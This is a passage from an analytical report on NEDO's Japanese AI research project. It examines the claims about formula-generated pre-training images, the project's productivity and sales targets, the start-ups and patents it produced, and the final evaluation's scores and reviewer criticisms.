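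The comparison is weaker than it looks because the usual figure comes from other models, which may have been built for harder tasks or tested more strictly. NEDO says the researchers used a model without pre-training as their baseline and gave both models the same number of real images. A better result in that test would show the expected benefit of pre-training, but not that images generated from formulas work better than photographs. NEDO also attributes the result obtained with 9,000 images to pre-training in general, without stating that the pre-training images came from formulas.

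In a fair test, the researchers would fine-tune three copies of the same model on the same 9,000 images: one without pre-training, one pre-trained on photographs and one pre-trained on formula-made images. They would compare the three on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data, and report missed lesions and false alarms separately, because a model described as "as accurate as specialists" could still do poorly on either.

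Even if the method passed that test, developers would still need many real images to check quality. If a type of lesion appears in one image in 1,000, a representative set of 9,000 contains about nine examples. Pre-training may help the model learn from those nine, but nine are too few to show that it detects the lesion reliably.

AIST has released the formula-made datasets and the pre-trained models. NEDO reports that developers have used them for medical images, video and 3D object detection, and that one company built an AI system with a twentieth of the usual real data. Chubu University used the method in a training tool for diagnosing eye diseases. People who learned with the tool were about 19 percentage points more accurate in their diagnoses than those who did not, but this result does not separate the effect of the pre-training from that of the rest of the tool. In 2025 AIST was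 planning to commercialise the method with a university start-up, and developers had begun to use formula-made images to train generative AI.

The open release also helps with quality management. In the guideline, AIST warns developers who reuse a trained model that testing the finished product is rarely enough if they know nothing about the model's original training data. If the model was pre-trained on formula-made images, they can inspect the whole pre-training dataset, which is seldom possible with photographs from the internet.

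## How the results were judged

NEDO set one modest target for the end of the project and two much larger ones for 2030. The end-of-project target was for at least 25 percent of the themes to be preparing a product or service by March 2025. NEDO counted 19 themes, including the two that failed the stage gate, so five were enough to meet the target.

By 2030, the project was meant to help raise Japan's labour productivity 20 percent above its 2020 level and help Japan win at least 12 percent of the world market for robotic process automation (RPA), software that does routine office work. Without the project, Japan's share was forecast to be 8 percent.

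Neither of the 2030 targets can show whether the project worked. Labour productivity, the value an economy adds per worker or per hour worked, also depends on investment, education and every other new technology. Nobody will be able to tell how much of a 20 percent rise came from the project's 19 research themes, and the project may have helped even if productivity rises by less.

### A target for sales

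NEDO recognised this problem in 2022 and added a target it could check. By fiscal 2030, at least five themes should have led to businesses with annual sales of 1 billion yen each. Five was again a quarter of the themes, and 1 billion yen was roughly the 2021 sales of Japan's twentieth-largest AI company.

NEDO has given two explanations for the change. NEDO's *（第81回）プロジェクト・制度評価分科会の評価結果について*, a two-page summary of the final evaluation, states that the reviewers at the interim evaluation had asked for something measurable. According to the final slides, NEDO added the target on its own initiative before the interim evaluation, because the criteria called for a measurable indicator. The second explanation fits the dates better, since NEDO had already included the five businesses and the 1 billion yen in its slides for the interim meeting on 28 September 2022.

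The new target is much smaller than the one for market share. NEDO worked out the market target as follows, in billions of dollars for 2030:

| | Without the project | With the project | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| World RPA market | 29.1 | 32 | 2.9 |
| Japan's share | 8% | 12% | 4 points |
| Japan's share in dollars | 2.3 | 3.8 | 1.5 |

Five businesses with sales of 1 billion yen each would bring in 5 billion yen, or about $33 million at the exchange rate NEDO used, which is roughly 2 percent of the extra $1.5 billion. The project would need about 225 such businesses to reach that amount through sales alone.

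NEDO acknowledges that direct sales will not be enough. It hopes to exceed the sales target and notes that one theme is aiming about ten times higher. But even if that theme sold 10 billion yen a year and four others sold 1 billion each, the total would be only about 6 percent of the $1.5 billion. NEDO expects the rest to come from spillovers, such as other companies' use of the technology it released openly, but it does not estimate their size. Much of the project had little to do with office software. Sales of a crystal-growth service or a childcare robot would count towards the sales target but would hardly change Japan's share of the RPA market.

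The baseline is also questionable. It rests partly on a 2017 forecast by the research firm Tractica, which put the RPA market at $5.1 billion in 2025. The market would have to grow almost sixfold in five years to reach $29.1 billion by 2030.

NEDO also used the sales target to argue that the project would pay for itself. With sales of more than 5 billion yen a year from fiscal 2030, the total would by fiscal 2032 pass the 13.85 billion yen spent on the project. This calculation compares the spending with sales rather than profit. At a 10% profit margin, sales of 5 billion yen would earn the businesses 500 million yen a year, and they would need almost 28 years to match the spending. A fairer calculation for a public project would use the value the businesses add, including wages, and exclude sales the companies would have made anyway.

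### Seventeen commercial efforts

By NEDO's count, the project far exceeded its target for March 2025, with 17 commercial efforts instead of five:

| Route to market | Efforts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Start-ups founded from the project | 2 | Equmenopolis, which sells Waseda University's English tutor |
| Start-ups still planned | 2 | Explainable diagnosis, story-writing support |
| Existing start-ups close to the researchers | 6 | Aicrystal (crystal growth), ChiCaRo (child development) |
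| Companies that took part | 6 | Mitsubishi Electric, Oki Electric, Kewpie |
| Association | 1 | AI Quality Management Initiative |

The figure of 17 is too high because NEDO counted a theme twice if both a start-up and a company planned to sell its results. Explainable diagnosis, for example, appears once for a start-up that is still being set up and once for GE Healthcare Japan, although the two intend to work together. Four themes appear twice, which leaves 13 distinct lines of work, still well above five.

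Only five of the 17 had started business by the final evaluation, but they came from different themes. Three are Equmenopolis, Aicrystal and ChiCaRo. The other two are a Nagoya Institute of Technology start-up that turns discussions into graphs and a Yokohama National University start-up that simplifies neural networks so that people can follow them. ChiCaRo began selling a child-development service to local governments in May 2025. Yamanashi Prefecture then chose it and two other companies from 30 applicants for a trial programme.

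NEDO interviewed the participants and found eight businesses planning sales of at least 1 billion yen in fiscal 2030. Ueda, the chair of the final evaluation, asked whether anyone outside the project had assessed these plans. NEDO replied that Equmenopolis and Aicrystal had raised money from venture capital funds, and that for the others it had relied on the companies' own goals. Venture capital funding is better evidence than a company's own plan, but it does not make sales of 1 billion yen likely, because investors often back companies that will probably fail in the hope that a few will grow very large.

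Another reviewer, Kenzaburo Tamaru of Microsoft Japan, pointed out that a business of this size needs the right people and organisation as well as money. NEDO said the companies were mainly responsible for their own growth, and that some had recruited chief executives from outside. It could offer them its start-up programmes, introductions to possible customers and space at trade fairs.

After the interim reviewers recommended business coaching, NEDO's start-up department sent advisers to the teams on three research themes for three to six sessions each. Two of the teams went on to start a business, and the third is preparing to. The teams had asked for help, so they may already have been keener than others to sell something. One participant particularly valued an adviser who knew how to get medical products approved in both Japan and the United States, expertise that a university would struggle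 to find.

Equmenopolis has continued to grow. In August 2026, *JSTnews*, the magazine of the Japan Science and Technology Agency, reported that many universities and local governments were using LANGX Speaking, the company's test and tutor. NEDO had reported tens of thousands of users in 2025. Yoichi Matsuyama, the chief executive, founded the company in 2022 and is now developing AI agents that assess people through conversation. The company has also used support from the Japan Science and Technology Agency, so NEDO deserves only part of the credit.

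Aicrystal had started business and raised venture capital by October 2025. It helps manufacturers find good settings for processes such as growing semiconductor crystals. Nagoya University was planning a consortium to let more companies use the method, and NEDO expected many to join.

### Patents and papers

NEDO wanted participants to publish technology that would be most useful if everyone had it, such as the quality guideline and the images generated from formulas, and to patent technology that would give a business an advantage. They were to keep know-how secret if it was hard to patent or if they could not tell when a competitor had copied it.

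Patents needed the most work. AI researchers usually publish their code with a paper or keep it secret, and few apply for patents. NEDO knew that investors look at patents, so it wanted at least one patent application from every theme heading for the market.

NEDO asked INPIT, a public body that gives advice on intellectual property, to send a specialist. INPIT did not normally do this for funding agencies but made an exception, and the specialist worked with the project from October 2020 to September 2024. NEDO also paid a research firm to divide each system into its functions and find the important patents on each. The resulting maps showed researchers where they could still apply for patents and where they might need to use someone else's.

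This seems to have changed what some teams did. One team that had concentrated on papers applied for a patent as soon as it saw its map. The team whose theme got furthest commercially had not planned any patents either. It later applied for some, and NEDO believes that these applications helped the team raise money.

The participants filed 83 patent applications, 64 in Japan and 19 abroad, and 19 of the 83 had been granted by the final evaluation. They also registered 14 designs.

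Participants published 814 papers and gave 1,615 talks and other presentations. Some work may be counted in both figures. At the interim evaluation, Ueda noticed that the same work was listed as both a conference paper and a presentation, and NEDO said it generally relied on what participants reported.

Before the final evaluation, Ueda also asked about quality. NEDO counted 22 papers in the top quarter of AI journals, using a list of 30 journals, and 128 presentations at conferences with one of the two highest grades in the CORE computer science ranking. The 22 papers are less than 3 percent of the total, but this understates the quality of the work because AI researchers often publish their best results at conferences, and the list would not include journals on medicine or crystal growth. A paper on a speech model that AIST developed with Carnegie Mellon University won a best paper award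 at EMNLP 2024, a leading conference on language processing. NEDO had not tracked citations by other researchers, which would have been more informative than the number of papers published.

### The final evaluation

Seven reviewers met on 31 October 2025, and their report went to NEDO's evaluation committee in January 2026. They graded the project from A to D on six criteria. An A, worth 3 points, means excellent. A B, worth 2, means that the project meets the standard but has room for improvement. A C or D, worth 1 or 0, means that it falls short. The NEDO report contains no C or D:

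| Criterion | A | B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path to the 2030 outcomes | 3 | 4 | 2.4 |
| Intellectual property and standards | 3 | 4 | 2.4 |
| Outcome targets and prospects | 3 | 4 | 2.4 |
| Output targets and results | 2 | 5 | 2.3 |
| Organisation of the project | 6 | 1 | 2.9 |
| Research plan and its management | 4 | 3 | 2.6 |

The reviewers liked NEDO's management best. They praised the patent support, the coaching and the quick response to generative AI. They gave output the lowest score, though they agreed that the project had fully met its targets. They noted that these were business targets, and they wanted more papers at the best conferences and journals and a better assessment of whether the technology was superior to the alternatives.

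The scores are good but ordinary for NEDO. In *評価結果から考察するNEDOプロジェクトにおける適正なアウトカム目標設定基準*, NEDO staff members 和田 and 間瀬 (2025) studied 38 NEDO projects that reviewers had evaluated in fiscal 2023 and 2024. The average score for outcome targets and prospects was about 2.4, the same as for this project. Projects whose results led directly to the target averaged 2.43, barely more than the 2.41 for those that could contribute only a part. A score of 2.4 is therefore little evidence of whether a target was sensible. 和田 and 間瀬 suggested that NEDO should make commercialisation the target and treat effects on whole markets as spillovers, which is close to what this project had done in 2022.

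The interim evaluation had given higher scores: 3.0 for the need for the project, 2.9 for management, 3.0 for results and 2.6 for the prospects of practical use. But it used different criteria and its grades had different meanings, so the lower scores in 2025 do not show that the project got worse.

Five of the seven reviewers had been involved with the project before. According to NEDO, three of them, including the deputy chair, Nobuhiro Yugami of Fujitsu, had sat on the project's advisory committees. The other two, Ueda and Tamaru, had taken part in the interim evaluation. Former advisers understand the research well, but these three were partly judging work they had helped to guide. They still asked some of the hardest questions at the meeting.

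### What the reviewers criticised

One of these questions was about co-evolution, the main idea of the project. Tomoko Matsui of the Institute of Statistical Mathematics, another former adviser, asked how NEDO had measured its overall effect on people, for example on what they knew or how well they made decisions. Shibata, the project manager, answered that every team had had to explain to the advisory committee where co-evolution took place in its work. When Matsui said she meant the project as a whole, NEDO said it had no such measure and promised to look for one. Shibata later said he had written a summary of co-evolution in every theme for his own use but had not shown it to the reviewers.

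Three years earlier, at the interim evaluation, Ueda had already asked how far the themes needed to get for the project to succeed. Tsujii, the project leader, replied that researchers could compare a language tutor with human examiners, but that many fields had no such standard. Nobody had agreed, for instance, how well a system must predict a factory worker's next move to be useful. This is a good reason not to use one test for every theme. But NEDO could still have asked each team to measure whether its users got better at the task and whether their input improved the system, and then reported how many teams found both improvements.

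Tomoko Inoue, an investor, asked whether the themes had measured their effect on labour productivity. Shibata said that NEDO's project staff could not survey the whole country and would rely on assessments by its strategy centre and the government. This did not answer Inoue's question about the themes. A team can time a task with and without its system, and a few such results would have given NEDO at least a starting point for estimating the wider effect. In their report, the reviewers called the causal link to national productivity unclear and asked NEDO to quantify it.

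Ueda thought NEDO had supported basic research less well than commercial work. He welcomed its decision to fund basic technology, but found most of the results closer to application and wanted more help for researchers aiming at journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. Shibata named the quality guideline and the images generated from formulas as important basic results. He said NEDO had tried to win public recognition for them through the media, but conceded this was not really an answer.

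The criticism is fair, but NEDO had been under pressure to commercialise its research. Reviewers of its previous AI programme had complained about weak commercial prospects, and the only numerical target for the whole project at its end was the share of themes preparing a product. A team that spent five years on a new theory would not have helped meet that target.

Yugami asked whether the participants had filed the patents they needed, regardless of the total number. Shibata said they had not filed enough. Patent specialists had told NEDO that the basic inventions were protected but that patents on the surrounding technology were missing. A start-up that patents a way to score spoken English, for example, may have to pay to enter the market for training hotel staff if a competitor has patented the use of such scores for that purpose. In future projects, NEDO plans to use patent maps to check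 afterwards how much of the important technology the participants' patents cover.

Matsui also felt that the teams had said little about the risks of their own systems. Shibata replied that all the teams knew about the quality guideline, and that those whose systems gave results directly to people were taking great care, especially as they moved towards the market. For example, NEDO gave ChiCaRo extra money in 2022 to improve the security of its childcare robot and obtain certification. But NEDO did not say how many teams had applied the guideline. NEDO's team leader, Doi, accepted that the themes could have done more and offered to share the findings of NEDO's next project, on AI safety, with the former participants.
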